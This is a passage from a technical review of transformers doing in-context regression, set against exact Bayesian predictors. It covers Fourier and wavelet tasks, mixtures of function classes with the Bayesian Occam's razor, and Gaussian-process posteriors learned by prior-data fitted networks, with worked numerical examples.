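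With wavelets, the exact predictor still has some error even without noise and with more examples than features, because the examples can miss part of the interval. A constant and 15 wavelets divide the interval into 16 equal steps. With the usual scaling of the wavelets and standard normal weights, the heights of these steps are independent. The posterior mean then repeats the output of any example on the same step as the query, and is zero if there is no such example. Its normalised error is the probability that the query's step contains none of the k examples, (15/16)ᵏ, which is 0.36 at 16 examples and 0.13 at 32. With Fourier series, every example carries some information about all the coefficients, and 21 examples are always enough to determine them.

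In this version of the task, the prediction rule is simpler than general least squares because it only has to match the query with examples on the same step. The hard part for a network is placing 15 sharp boundaries. GPT-2-style feed-forward layers compute continuous functions, so they can only approximate a jump with a steep slope, and inputs near a boundary may end up on the wrong side. The larger model's result shows that a transformer can overcome this, but not whether the extra depth or the extra width was responsible.

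### Frequencies that change between prompts

The random Fourier series use the same ten frequencies in every prompt, so a network can store the waves in its weights. More recent work suggests that standard transformers struggle when the period varies. *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tests transformer neural processes, which are transformers trained to output a mean and a standard deviation for each query. It compares the plain version with one that gives attention the differences between inputs, and with a new version that adds waves chosen separately for each context.

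Their method first subtracts the mean from the context outputs, multiplies them by a sine and a cosine at each frequency on a fixed grid, and averages the products. These averages are large at frequencies that fit the data. Up to scale, they are the coefficients that one gradient step from zero would produce in a regression on the same sines and cosines. A small network then groups them into a few frequency bands. The method draws frequencies from those bands and adds the corresponding waves to the representation of each input.

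The table shows the log-likelihood of the correct outputs, where higher is better.

| Functions | Plain transformer | With input differences | With added waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, not periodic | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| Sawtooth | −0.16 | 2.70 | 2.92 |
| Periodic | −0.35 | 0.20 | 1.12 |

The three versions hardly differ on smooth functions. On periodic functions, the added waves raise the log-likelihood by 1.47 over the plain transformer, so the density at the correct output is about four times as high on a typical query. The sawtooth results are less specific to frequency, because input differences alone recover most of the loss. The plain model's main problem there may have been relating positions to each other.

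Chen and colleagues did not compute the exact posterior, so their results rank the models without showing how far the best one is from the optimum. If the period is known, the posterior mean is linear in the outputs, as it is for the random Fourier series. When the period varies and is unknown, the exact prediction averages over all possible periods, weighted by how well each explains the context, and no single least-squares fit on fixed waves gives that average.

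## Mixtures of simple and complex functions: where a preference for simplicity comes from

A predictor has a simplicity bias if it favours the simpler functions when several fit the examples in a prompt. In 2023, Panwar and colleagues tested whether transformers have this bias in context by training them on mixtures of function classes. To generate each prompt, they picked a class at random, for instance Fourier series with no frequency above 4, and then picked a random function from that class. The prompt does not name the class, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

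### The posterior mean of a mixture

Let α_c be the prior probability of class c, and let μ_c(P) be the posterior mean for a predictor that already knows the class. Every possible function belongs to some class, so one can average within each class first and then across classes:

μ(P) = Σ p(c | P) μ_c(P), summed over the classes c

Bayes' theorem gives the weights:

p(c | P) ∝ α_c p(y | X, c)

The second factor is the marginal likelihood of the class. The exact posterior for sparse weights already had this form, with each of the 1,140 supports as a class.

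If the functions in a class are weighted sums of fixed features with normal weights, the outputs are jointly normal with some covariance matrix C, and

log p(y | X, c) = −½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log det C + constant

Giving the class more features makes C larger. The first term improves because the outputs look less extreme. The second term gets worse because a density has to integrate to one, so a class that spreads its probability over a larger range of outputs gives less density to each of them. This penalty on flexible classes is known as the Bayesian Occam's razor, and it applies even when all classes are equally likely beforehand.

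It also lets a single predictor suit functions of unknown complexity. For example, *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer that approximates the posterior mean can reach the optimal error rate for each task even when the function's smoothness is unknown.

### One weight or two

Suppose functions in the simple class have one weight, f(x) = w₁x₁, and functions in the complex class have two, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights are standard normal, the classes are equally likely, and there is no noise. The context is a single example with x = (1, 1). Its output has variance 1 under the simple class and variance 2 under the complex class.

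| Output y | Density, simple class | Density, complex class | Probability of simple class | Posterior mean weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.391 | 0.279 | 0.58 | (0.16, 0.04) |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.52 | (0.76, 0.24) |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.104 | 0.34 | (1.34, 0.66) |

Both classes can fit any single output exactly. The simple class is more probable for small outputs because it concentrates its probability there. Above 1.18 the complex class is more probable, because an output of 2 requires a weight of 2 in the simple class but only two weights of 1 in the complex class. The marginal likelihood therefore isn't always higher for the simpler class.

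With one example, the comparison depends entirely on scale. If the two weights in the complex class had variance ½ each, the output would have the same distribution under both classes, and the probabilities would stay at 0.5.

A second example shows the effect of flexibility more clearly. Suppose the weights have variance 1 again, the second example has x = (1, −1), and both outputs are 1. Both classes can fit these examples with the weights (1, 0). But the simple class always gives the two inputs the same output, while the complex class can give them any pair of outputs. If the outputs have noise with standard deviation σ, the odds in favour of the simple class are √(1 + 2/σ²), which is 1.7 to 1 for σ = 1, 14 to 1 for σ = 0.1 and 141 to 1 for σ = 0.01. Without noise, the simple class has probability 1.

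### Do transformers average over classes?

Panwar and colleagues tested the mixture formula on two classes of linear functions with ten weights. The first weight is always 3 in one class and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine are standard normal. The two classes are equally flexible, so the experiment tests the averaging separately from any effect of complexity.

The transformer's errors almost coincided with those of the exact mixture posterior, and its implied weights were nearly identical to the exact ones at every context length. With no examples, its implied first weight was about 0, the average of 3 and −3, and it moved to the correct value as examples were added. When one class had a prior probability of two thirds, the weight started at about 1, the prior-weighted average. When every input in a prompt had a first coordinate of zero, the examples carried no information about the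 class, and the weight stayed near 0. A model that picked one class would have given 3 or −3. This is some of the best evidence for Bayesian averaging in any of these experiments, because the transformer is compared with the exact posterior and picking the most probable class would give visibly different answers.

One apparent failure also matches the exact posterior. Panwar and colleagues trained a model on an even mixture of dense normal weights and sign vectors, then tested it with the outputs rescaled to unit variance. The model followed least squares even when the weights were rescaled sign vectors, and they suggest that it is not robust to unfamiliar prompts. But the rescaled weights are ±0.22, so no vector of +1s and −1s fits the examples. The sign-vector class therefore has zero posterior probability, and the posterior mean is the minimum-norm least-squares solution of the dense class.

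### Fourier series with an unknown range

The Fourier mixture of Panwar and colleagues has ten equally likely classes. Class M contains a constant and the waves of frequency 1 to M, for M from 1 to 10. Frequency n is in every class with M ≥ n, so it appears with probability (11 − n)/10, which falls from 1 for the slowest wave to 0.1 for the fastest.

They also divided the coefficients in each class by a constant meant to give the outputs unit variance. With standard normal coefficients, outputs in class M have a variance of M + 1, so without this step the classes with many waves would contribute most of the training loss. The right constant is √(M + 1), but they list the maximum frequency instead. If that means each class's own maximum, M, the output variance falls from 2 in the narrowest class to 0.11 in the widest. The choice of constant changes how strongly the prior favours slow waves.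 The table compares the expected power (the mean of aₙ² + bₙ²) of the slowest and fastest waves before any examples.

| Coefficients divided by | Expected power at frequency 1, relative to frequency 10 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| √(M + 1) | 22 |
| M | 155 |

After two examples, the transformer's predictions had much more power at low frequencies than at high ones. With enough examples, it recovered the true range of frequencies. The model trained only on the class with all ten frequencies had a flat spectrum after two examples, so the preference depended on the training distribution.

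The preference for simplicity appears after a single example. With outputs of unit variance, the first output y has the same distribution under every class, so each class keeps its probability of 0.1. The posterior mean within class M gives every wave an amplitude of |y|/(M + 1). Averaged over the classes, the amplitude is 0.20|y| at frequency 1 and 0.009|y| at frequency 10. This preference comes entirely from the prior, because the marginal likelihood is still the same for every class.

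Panwar and colleagues then reversed the mixture. Every class had a maximum frequency of 5, but the minimum varied, so all five classes included frequency 5 and only one included frequency 1. The trained model's predictions were now strongly biased towards high frequencies when it had few examples. The exact prediction after one example, again with unit variance, has amplitude 0.46|y| at frequency 5 and 0.04|y| at frequency 1.

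The reversed mixture also separates two meanings of "simple" that coincide in the first mixture: having few coefficients and varying slowly. The marginal likelihood penalises classes with many free coefficients, whatever their frequencies. The class with the fewest coefficients contains only the slowest wave in the first mixture but only the fastest in the reversed mixture, where the penalty therefore favours rapidly varying functions.

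The error curves are less informative than the spectra. The transformer's error fell between the errors of least squares on the true range of frequencies and least squares on all ten. The exact mixture posterior's error must also fall in that range, because the posterior uses less information than the first method and more than the second, but so would the errors of many other predictors. Panwar and colleagues did not plot the exact posterior, although it requires only ten small Gaussian calculations per prompt. Its error reaches zero by 2M + 2 examples, for the same reason that s + 1 examples identify a sparse vector. For functions with no frequency above 4 (M = 4), that is 10 examples, compared with 21 for a predictor that ignores the classes.

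### Regression in half the dimensions

The Fourier mixture's prior already favours low frequencies, so it doesn't test the marginal-likelihood penalty separately. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) drew simple and complex functions equally often. In half of the training prompts, all d weights are standard normal. In the other half, only the first d/2 are, and the rest are zero. They trained a 12-layer transformer, the same size as Garg and colleagues', on contexts of 39 noiseless examples, with d = 10 and d = 20.

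With at least d/2 but fewer than d examples from the simple class, least squares on the first d/2 coordinates and minimum-norm least squares on all d coordinates both fit the context exactly but give different predictions. On average over 2,000 contexts, the transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the d/2-coordinate solution. On prompts from the complex class, its predictions were close to those of the solution using all d coordinates.

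Deora and colleagues explain this with the exact Bayes mixture, which weights the two least-squares solutions by the marginal likelihoods of their classes. Their proof bounds the ratio of these likelihoods for large d. With more than d/2 noiseless examples, however, the two likelihoods are densities over spaces of different dimension, so their ratio doesn't give the odds. The correct odds are even more extreme, because the complex class has probability zero of producing outputs that the first d/2 weights can fit exactly. If those weights do fit the outputs exactly, the simple class is certain for any d.

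The gradual trade-off between fit and flexibility therefore happens in the first d/2 examples. The next table gives the geometric mean, over random prompts, of the odds in favour of the simple class when d = 20 and the function comes from that class. The last column assumes that the weights in the complex class are scaled down so that the outputs of both classes have the same variance.

| Examples | Odds with weights of variance 1 | Odds with equal output variance |
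|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 |
| 5 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 8 | 12 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 135 to 1 | 52 to 1 |
| 11 | certain | certain |

Most of the penalty at ten examples remains after adjusting for scale, so it is mainly a penalty on flexibility. At five examples, the exact prediction is roughly three quarters of one solution plus a quarter of the other. Deora and colleagues derived this mixture but plotted only the model's distance from each solution. For 11 to 19 examples, those distances are enough to check the model against the exact prediction, because the simple solution is the exact posterior mean. For one to nine examples, they show which solution the model is closer to, but not whether it averages the two in the right proportion.

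Their other main experiment uses Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the last few. Models trained on chains where each symbol depends on either the last one or the last three learned to use two-symbol statistics for the first kind and four-symbol statistics for the second.

### Separating the three sources

A preference for simple functions can come from the prior probability of simple classes, from the marginal-likelihood penalty on flexible classes, or from the network and its training. The two Fourier mixtures are good evidence for the first, because changing the training distribution reversed the preference while the type of network stayed the same.

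Isolating the penalty for complexity requires a prior that is neutral or favours the complex class. Deora and colleagues varied the share of simple chains in training from 10 to 90 per cent, and even at 10 per cent the model learned to use two-symbol statistics on them. At that share, the prior odds against the simple class are 9 to 1, or 2.2 in natural logarithms. With three symbols, a chain that looks back one step has 6 free parameters and one that looks back three steps has 54. The usual approximation to the penalty is half the logarithm of the sequence length per parameter, or 137 for the 48 extra parameters at 300 symbols. Those parameters also improve the fit by chance, which offsets about 24 of the penalty. The approximation is rough at this length, but the penalty is clearly far larger than 2.2.

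In both experiments, the complex class contains the simple one. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) points out that a model could handle such nested classes by preferring the smaller class until the evidence rules it out. The paper therefore tests two classes of permutations of 12 items that do not overlap: the 10,395 that swap the items in pairs and the 246,400 that rotate them in groups of three. The class probabilities implied by the transformers' outputs were on average within 0.004 of the exact ones.

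That agreement is impressive, but most of the evidence in this task still comes from ruling out a class. For example, if a context shows item a going to b and b going to a, the function cannot be a rotation in threes. The penalty on the larger class is small at first. If the context shows a going to b and c going to d, with four different items, the probability of the smaller class rises only from 0.5 to 0.53.

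A control for the third source, the network's own preference for simple explanations, is to train on the complex class alone and then test on simple functions. Deora and colleagues did this for both tasks. The regression model stayed close to least squares on all d coordinates, and the Markov models' predictions did not match two-symbol statistics most closely. A strong preference for simplicity should have appeared in these tests. The Markov control is more convincing, because nothing in the regression model's training would lead it to single out the first d/2 coordinates.

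### Does the network add a bias of its own?

Panwar and colleagues conclude that "Transformers do not add any extra inductive bias of their own", because they emulate the Bayesian predictor. Elsewhere they limit their claims about Bayesian prediction to high-capacity models, meaning those large enough for the task. This limit matters because several of their experiments show preferences that the prior can't explain.

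The reversed Fourier mixture is one of them. With a maximum frequency of 5, training converged much more slowly than on the mixture that favours low frequencies. With a maximum of 10, the model failed to learn the mixture at all. The original and reversed mixtures with ten frequencies contain equally many waves on average, so the number of coefficients can't be the reason. The waves in the reversed mixture are faster, so the network or its training must handle slow waves more easily. The finished model can prefer high frequencies if it learns the task, but it is less likely to learn a task that requires this preference.

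Model size has a similar effect. Deora and colleagues trained six-layer transformers of different widths on the Markov mixture. The narrowest, with a width of 30, learned the two-symbol statistics but not the four-symbol ones, while all the wider models learned both. A small model may look as if it prefers simple explanations when it has learned only the simple class. They also found that LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, needed considerably more capacity than transformers to identify the right class consistently.

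Training can also favour the more complex class. When Panwar and colleagues first mixed dense and sparse weights in equal shares, the model followed least squares on both and did not use sparsity. The outputs have a variance of 20 for dense weights and 3 for sparse ones, so they suspected that the dense prompts dominated the training signal. The same network learned both classes when they raised the share of sparse prompts to 87 per cent, which makes the two classes contribute almost equally to the output variance (0.87 × 3 and 0.13 × 20 are both about 2.6). It also did so when they normalised the outputs instead, so lack of capacity was not the cause. Without the curriculum, the model trained on the 87 per cent mixture still did not use sparsity after 500,000 steps but had learned to by 800,000.

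The order in which networks learn things can explain some of these results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent learn low-order statistics of their data before higher-order ones. This tendency varies with the training method. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization in LLMs* (2026) proves that a variant called SAM gives transformers a weaker simplicity bias than ordinary gradient descent. The architecture also contributes. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* cites evidence that transformers have difficulty learning sensitive functions, whose output changes easily with small changes to the input.

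Training may also favour simpler prediction rules. Panwar and colleagues trained models on prompts drawn from a fixed list of 128 to 2,048 linear functions. They found that the models first predicted like ridge regression, which is optimal for the full normal distribution, and only later moved towards the posterior for the list. They speculate that the normal distribution is simpler to learn than a long list of arbitrary vectors.

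*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a quantitative model. It describes a transformer's output as a weighted average of the two Bayesian predictors, one for the list and one for the full distribution. The weights depend on how well each predictor fits the training data and how complex it is to implement. With three fitted parameters, the model closely predicted transformers' outputs throughout training on three tasks, including under conditions not used for fitting. During part of training, the network's predictions follow a prior that differs from the one it was trained on, which conflicts with the claim that the network adds nothing.

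These sources are much harder to separate in a language model trained on ordinary text. Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 strings of bits with labels that fitted two rules: copy the first bit, or take the majority of three other bits. On new strings where the rules disagreed, the model mostly followed the copying rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with the majority rule. A Bayesian Occam's razor would produce this pattern, but nobody knows how often each rule occurs in GPT-4's training data. The preference could equally come from a prior that favours copying or from the way the network learned.

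## Gaussian processes with a known kernel

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its kernel κ(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. Linear functions with normal weights and the random Fourier series are special cases, but a kernel can also describe functions that no finite list of features generates. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

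κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how fast the functions vary. Function values are almost equal at inputs much closer together than ℓ and almost independent at inputs several length scales apart. When the kernel and the noise level are the same in every prompt, a network can store them in its weights, and the whole posterior predictive distribution has a closed form.

### The exact prediction

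Let G be the matrix of kernel values between the context inputs, c the vector of kernel values between those inputs and the query x, and σ² the noise variance. The next output then has a normal distribution with

mean = cᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = κ(x, x) + σ² − cᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹c

The mean is a weighted sum of the context outputs. The variance is the prior variance minus the amount that the examples explain.

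Suppose ℓ = 1, the noise variance is 0.1, the context contains the points (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the query is 0.5. The kernel value is 0.6065 between the two examples and 0.8825 between each example and the query. By symmetry, both outputs get the weight 0.8825 / (1 + 0.1 + 0.6065) = 0.5171, so the predictive mean is 0.517. The predictive variance is 1.1 − 2 × 0.8825 × 0.5171 = 0.187, of which 0.1 is noise and 0.087 is uncertainty about the function.

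The formula for the variance doesn't include the outputs, so if they were 5 and −5, the mean would be 0 but the variance would still be 0.187. This gives a simple way to test a trained network. With the inputs fixed, changing the outputs should change its predictive mean but not its predictive variance.

As in the Gaussian linear case, matching the posterior mean can't show whether a network averages over functions, because the single best-fitting function gives the same predictions. The variance is more informative because that function doesn't determine it.

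### A network that outputs a distribution

Müller and colleagues tested their prior-data fitted networks on this problem in 2021. They drew inputs uniformly from the unit cube and outputs jointly from a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, then trained a transformer to predict held-out outputs. The length scale was 0.6 and the noise variance was 0.0001. Their transformer has no position encodings, so the order of the examples cannot affect its predictions. Each query attends to the examples but not to other queries.

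The network outputs a probability for each of a set of bins covering the range of outputs, and the predicted density is constant within each bin. Müller and colleagues chose the bin edges so that all bins are equally likely under the prior, so bins are narrow where outputs are common and wide where they are rare. When the range is unbounded, half of a normal curve replaces the constant density in the first and last bins.

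For a normal distribution with standard deviation s, bins of width w add about w²/(24s²) to the log loss if w is no larger than s. In this task, the standard deviation is 0.01 for the noise and 1 for the function values. With 250 equally likely bins, the middle bins would be about 0.01 wide and would add at most about 0.04.

Müller and colleagues also trained the network with a normal distribution as its output, and report that the binned output performed markedly better. This is surprising because the exact prediction is normal, so a normal output could match it perfectly. Bins probably help by making training easier.

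In plots with one-dimensional inputs, the network's means and 95 per cent intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones at length scales of 0.6 and 0.1. Müller and colleagues also tested five-dimensional inputs with up to 2,000 examples, using 1,000 test datasets at each size and one query per dataset. The network's log loss was very close to that of the exact posterior, and the gap shrank as the number of training datasets grew.

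This is strong evidence of near-optimal prediction because the benchmark is exact. However, the log loss is not very sensitive to small errors. Shifting the predicted mean by a fifth of a standard deviation raises the loss by only 0.02. An average over 1,000 queries has a standard error at least that large, although comparing both predictors on the same queries would reduce the noise. The closed form makes it possible to measure the distance between the two distributions directly, which is more precise.

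### One correction per layer

Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, show how a transformer could compute this distribution. Both formulas need cᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹v, with v = y for the mean and v = c for the variance. Attention can't invert a matrix in one step, but it can carry out Richardson iteration, which approaches the same answer through repeated corrections. The estimate u starts at zero everywhere, and each iteration replaces it by

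u(x) ← (1 − ησ²) u(x) + η Σ κ(xᵢ, x)(vᵢ − u(xᵢ))

where η is the step size. The sum corrects the estimate at x by the current errors at the examples, weighted by how closely each example is related to x. The factor 1 − ησ² shrinks the estimate to allow for noise.

As in the constructions for Lasso, one attention layer can perform one iteration, but here its scores must equal the kernel values. The layer updates the estimate at the query and at every example. Its scores depend only on the inputs, while the quantities it sums contain the outputs. *Decoupled-Value Attention for Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) bases its attention design on the same property of kernels.

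The construction needs an extra first layer. The recursion for the variance uses the kernel values between the query and the examples as its targets, so this layer writes those values into the examples' positions. Each later layer updates the mean and the variance in parallel, in separate coordinates. A mask keeps the query from counting as an example.

With a step size of 0.5, the worked example develops as follows.

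| Iterations | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.441 | 0.321 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 0.515 | 0.190 |
| Exact | 0.517 | 0.187 |

Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023) gave the construction for the mean earlier, in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*. They proved that attention with kernel scores performs one step of gradient descent per layer on the function itself. If the kernel matches the one that generated the data, the prediction approaches the Bayes-optimal one as the number of layers grows. Their recursion has no shrinking term, so it converges to the posterior mean for noiseless outputs, which is 0.549 in the worked example. Kang and colleagues add the noise term, the variance and the step from the mean and variance to a full distribution.

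### How fast the corrections converge

Kang and colleagues prove that the error in the mean after L iterations is at most

exp(−η(λ_min + σ²)L) · ‖c‖ ‖y‖ / (λ_min + σ²)

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of G. The bound holds for step sizes below 1/(λ_max + σ²), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The error therefore shrinks exponentially with depth, but slowly if λ_min and the noise are both small.

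In the worked example, the eigenvalues are 1.607 for the sum of the two outputs and 0.393 for their difference. Each iteration removes 85 per cent of the error in the part that depends on the sum, but only 25 per cent in the part that depends on the difference. The prediction at x = 0.5 depends only on the sum, because that point is equally far from both examples, and it comes within 0.01 of the exact mean after three iterations. The prediction at x = 0 also depends on the difference and takes 14 iterations to reach the same accuracy.

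λ_min is small when examples are close together. If the two inputs were 0 and 0.1, λ_min would be 0.005, and halving the error in the difference would take 13 iterations with noise and 278 without it. Kang and colleagues also note that noise makes the outputs harder to predict but the equations easier to solve.

The bound is pessimistic for noisy data because the slow components often have little effect on the prediction. When κ(x, x) = 1, a component with eigenvalue λ adds at most λ/(λ + σ²) to the average squared distance from the posterior mean, even if the network ignores that component. For the inputs 0 and 0.1 with a noise variance of 0.1, this maximum is about 0.05.

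### From two numbers to bins

A normal density with mean μ and variance τ is proportional to exp(μy/τ − y²/2τ). In the construction, a small feed-forward network converts μ and τ into the coefficients μ/τ and −1/(2τ). For each bin, the output layer multiplies the first coefficient by the bin's midpoint and the second by the midpoint squared, then adds the results. A softmax turns these sums into probabilities.

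This treats the density as constant across each bin, so narrower bins are more accurate. In the worked example, with bins of width 0.5, the bin from 0 to 0.5 gets a probability of 0.381 instead of 0.368, and the bin from 0.5 to 1 gets 0.399 instead of 0.384.

Kang and colleagues measure accuracy by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. They prove that some choice of weights keeps this distance below a constant times

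exp(−η(λ_min + σ²)L) + δ + 1/C + ε

Here δ is the error of the feed-forward network, C is the number of bins, and ε is the probability that the output falls outside every bin. A wide enough head easily makes the last three terms small, so depth is usually the main limit.

They then trained networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 bins on two tasks. One used linear functions with five weights and 128 to 512 examples, and the other used an RBF kernel with two input coordinates and 64 to 128 examples. On both tasks, the average distance from the exact distribution fell steadily as they added layers or bins.

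The distance fell roughly as a power of the number of layers, which is slower than exponential. The two rates are compatible because the total error is a sum of many parts, each shrinking exponentially at a different rate. The first few layers remove the parts that shrink fastest, so later layers reduce the error less and less.

### More examples than in training

The recursion converges only if the step size is below 2/(λ_max + σ²). For the linear and RBF kernels, λ_max grows in proportion to the number of examples, so a step size that converges on short contexts can fail to converge on longer ones. Suppose five examples all have input 0 and output 1, and the query is also 0. With a noise variance of 0.1, the exact mean is 0.98 and the step size must be below 0.39. With a step size of 0.5, the first three predictions are 2.5, −1.4 and 4.6.

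Kang and colleagues prevent this by dividing each update by s(x) = Σ κ(xᵢ, x), the sum of the kernel values at x. The recursion still has the same solution, but the range of safe step sizes no longer depends on the number of examples. In the five-example case, the first three predictions become 0.500, 0.745 and 0.865. Standard softmax attention also divides by the sum of its scores, so this version is closer to an ordinary transformer.

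The trained networks behaved as this analysis predicts. Kang and colleagues trained 32-layer networks on contexts of 64 to 128 examples with eight input coordinates, then tested them on contexts of 40 to 200 examples. Outside the training range, the distance from the exact distribution rose sharply without normalisation but stayed stable with it.

Even with normalisation, long contexts are harder than short ones. Kang and colleagues prove that the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue still grows in proportion to the number of examples, and that a depth of the same order is enough to reach a given accuracy. For 1,024 examples in 16 dimensions, their formula gives a depth of at least several hundred layers for an error of 1 per cent.

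Trained networks need far fewer. The table shows how often the true output fell inside the 90 per cent intervals of networks trained on at most 256 examples in 16 dimensions. Each figure is an average over 4,096 test prompts, so its standard error is about 0.005.

| Layers | 256 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.890 | 0.848 |
| 16 | 0.901 | 0.877 |
| 32 | 0.905 | 0.897 |

At four times the longest training context, the 32-layer network's intervals still contain the output close to 90 per cent of the time, while the eight-layer network's intervals miss it too often. In a related experiment, Kang and colleagues raised the maximum training context from 128 to 512 examples, which improved predictions beyond the training range. At any given depth and training range, however, the predictions still moved further from the exact distribution as the test context grew.

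Coverage is a weaker check than this distance, because an interval can have the right coverage on average while being too wide for some queries and too narrow for others. But the eight-layer network's intervals are too narrow, whereas stopping the constructed recursion early, with a small constant step size, would make them too wide. In the worked example, the variance after one iteration is 0.321, while the average squared error of the prediction, over outputs drawn from the prior, is only 0.207. A nominal 90 per cent interval would then contain the output 96 per cent of the time. The trained network is therefore probably not just running a shortened version of that recursion. Its layers can have different step sizes, and training may have tuned these to contexts of up to 256 examples.

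### Queries far from the examples

Kang and colleagues also applied the method to house prices per square foot in the Sacramento area, with longitude and latitude as inputs. They fitted a Gaussian process to the data, trained a 32-layer network on synthetic data from the fitted process, and gave the network the real prices as context. The network's means and 5 and 95 per cent quantiles closely matched those of the exact Gaussian process, except in regions with no nearby observations.

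One possible cause is the normalisation. At an example, the sum s(x) includes the example's own kernel value, so it can't be close to zero. The sum at the query has no such term, so s(x) is tiny if the query lies far from all the examples. Each iteration multiplies the old estimate at the query by 1 − ησ²/s(x). When s(x) is below ησ²/2, this factor is less than −1, and errors grow from layer to layer.

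In the worked example, this happens for a query at x = 4, three length scales from the nearest example. There s(x) is 0.011, which makes the factor −3.4 at a step size of 0.5. The exact mean is −0.008, but the first four normalised iterations give 0.01, −0.13, 0.33 and −1.22. The unnormalised recursion avoids this problem because its corrections at a distant query are very small. Normalisation, which makes the construction stable for long contexts, can therefore make it unstable for isolated queries. This is consistent with the theorem on depth, because the theorem covers large numbers of examples and s(x) grows as examples accumulate around a query.

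The Sacramento data have a fitted noise variance of 0.70, while the kernel's largest value is 0.44. With a step size of 0.5, the recursion would converge for a query with a single neighbour only if the two were within about 1.4 length scales of each other. The trained network may have learned weights that avoid this restriction, so the explanation is only a conjecture. Alternatively, isolated queries may have been rare in training and had little effect on the loss.

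The experiments with a shifted input distribution don't settle this. Kang and colleagues trained on normally distributed inputs and tested on inputs drawn uniformly from a box around zero. Networks with at least 16 layers and training contexts of up to 512 examples still performed close to the exact posterior, except for one that had trained poorly. But the uniform inputs have a third of the variance of the training inputs, so test queries were closer to the examples than in training. Moving the query steadily away from the examples would be a better test. The predicted mean should then return to zero and the variance rise to κ(x, x) + σ².

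### From the construction to ordinary networks

As with the Lasso constructions, the theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge. The design of their trained networks left little room for a different method. The attention scores are kernel values, most entries that are zero in the construction stay at zero, and the conversion from mean and variance to bins is fixed apart from two scaling factors. The experiments therefore show that training can find good values for the remaining weights, though it doesn't always. In eight dimensions, a 16-layer network did worse than shallower ones, probably because of a problem in training.

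Cheng and colleagues proved that, when the attention scores match a kernel, the weights that perform gradient descent are a stationary point of the training loss, meaning that small changes to the weights have no first-order effect on the loss. In their experiments, training consistently reached this point, and accuracy was highest when the attention scores matched the kernel that had generated the data. These networks were also simplified, with only attention layers.

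The PFN of Müller and colleagues is much closer to an ordinary transformer, with softmax attention and a learned output layer. It comes very close to the exact distribution, but this accuracy doesn't show how it computes its predictions. If it ran Richardson iteration, its layers should correct the parts of the prediction with large eigenvalues before those with small ones. One could test this by fitting a linear readout of the posterior mean at each layer and checking which parts of the error disappear first.

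In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) describe the earlier evidence on how closely PFNs match their target as surprisingly thin. They trained PFNs on classification tasks whose labels came from small random neural networks, and compared them with a reference posterior from 24 Markov chains per task. The reference was slightly better, and the gap was largest at context sizes that were rare in training.

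Hülskamp and colleagues also found that PFNs trained from different random starting points still made different predictions, even with more training data or larger networks. Averaging several networks consistently improved the predictions, so part of each network's error is specific to its training run. Comparing networks can't detect the errors they share. A Gaussian process with a known kernel would be a good setting for measuring these shared errors, because the exact posterior is available for every prompt.

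## Gaussian processes with an unknown kernel

People who fit a Gaussian process to real data seldom know how fast the function varies, how large its values are or how noisy the measurements will be, so they usually put a prior on these quantities too. For a transformer, this means the length scale, the output scale (the variance of the function's values) and the noise level change from prompt to prompt, and the network has to infer them from the examples.

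### A weighted mixture of predictions

Let θ stand for the kernel's parameters and the noise variance. For any fixed θ, the prediction is the normal distribution from the previous section. The exact prediction averages these distributions:

p(y | P) = ∫ p(y | P, θ) p(θ | P) dθ

The weight p(θ | P) is proportional to the prior probability of θ times its marginal likelihood, so each kernel has the same role as a function class in the Fourier mixtures. The integral generally has no closed form, because θ enters through the inverse and determinant of a matrix. One exception is when the only unknown is a scale shared by the function and the noise, and that scale has an inverse-gamma prior. The prediction is then a Student t distribution. If the list of kernels is finite, the integral becomes a sum.

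Suppose the RBF length scale ℓ is either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability, and the noise variance is 0.1. The context contains the points (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the query is at 2. The covariance between the two outputs is 0.135 for the short length scale and 0.882 for the long one. The joint density of the observed outputs is 0.065 under the short length scale and 0.146 under the long one, so the long one has a posterior probability of 0.69.

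At the query, the short length scale gives a mean of 0.11 and a variance of 1.08, while the long one gives a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.37. The mixture has a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.67. The weighted average of the two variances contributes 0.59 of that variance, and the difference between the two means contributes 0.09.

The usual approximation is to find the most probable kernel and treat it as certain. The table compares this plug-in method with the exact mixture for three pairs of outputs, with variances in brackets.

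| Outputs at 0 and 1 | Probability of ℓ = 2 | Exact mixture | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.69 | 0.55 (0.67) | 0.75 (0.37) |
| 1 and 0 | 0.42 | −0.12 (0.79) | −0.02 (1.08) |
| 1 and −1 | 0.05 | −0.19 (1.11) | −0.14 (1.08) |

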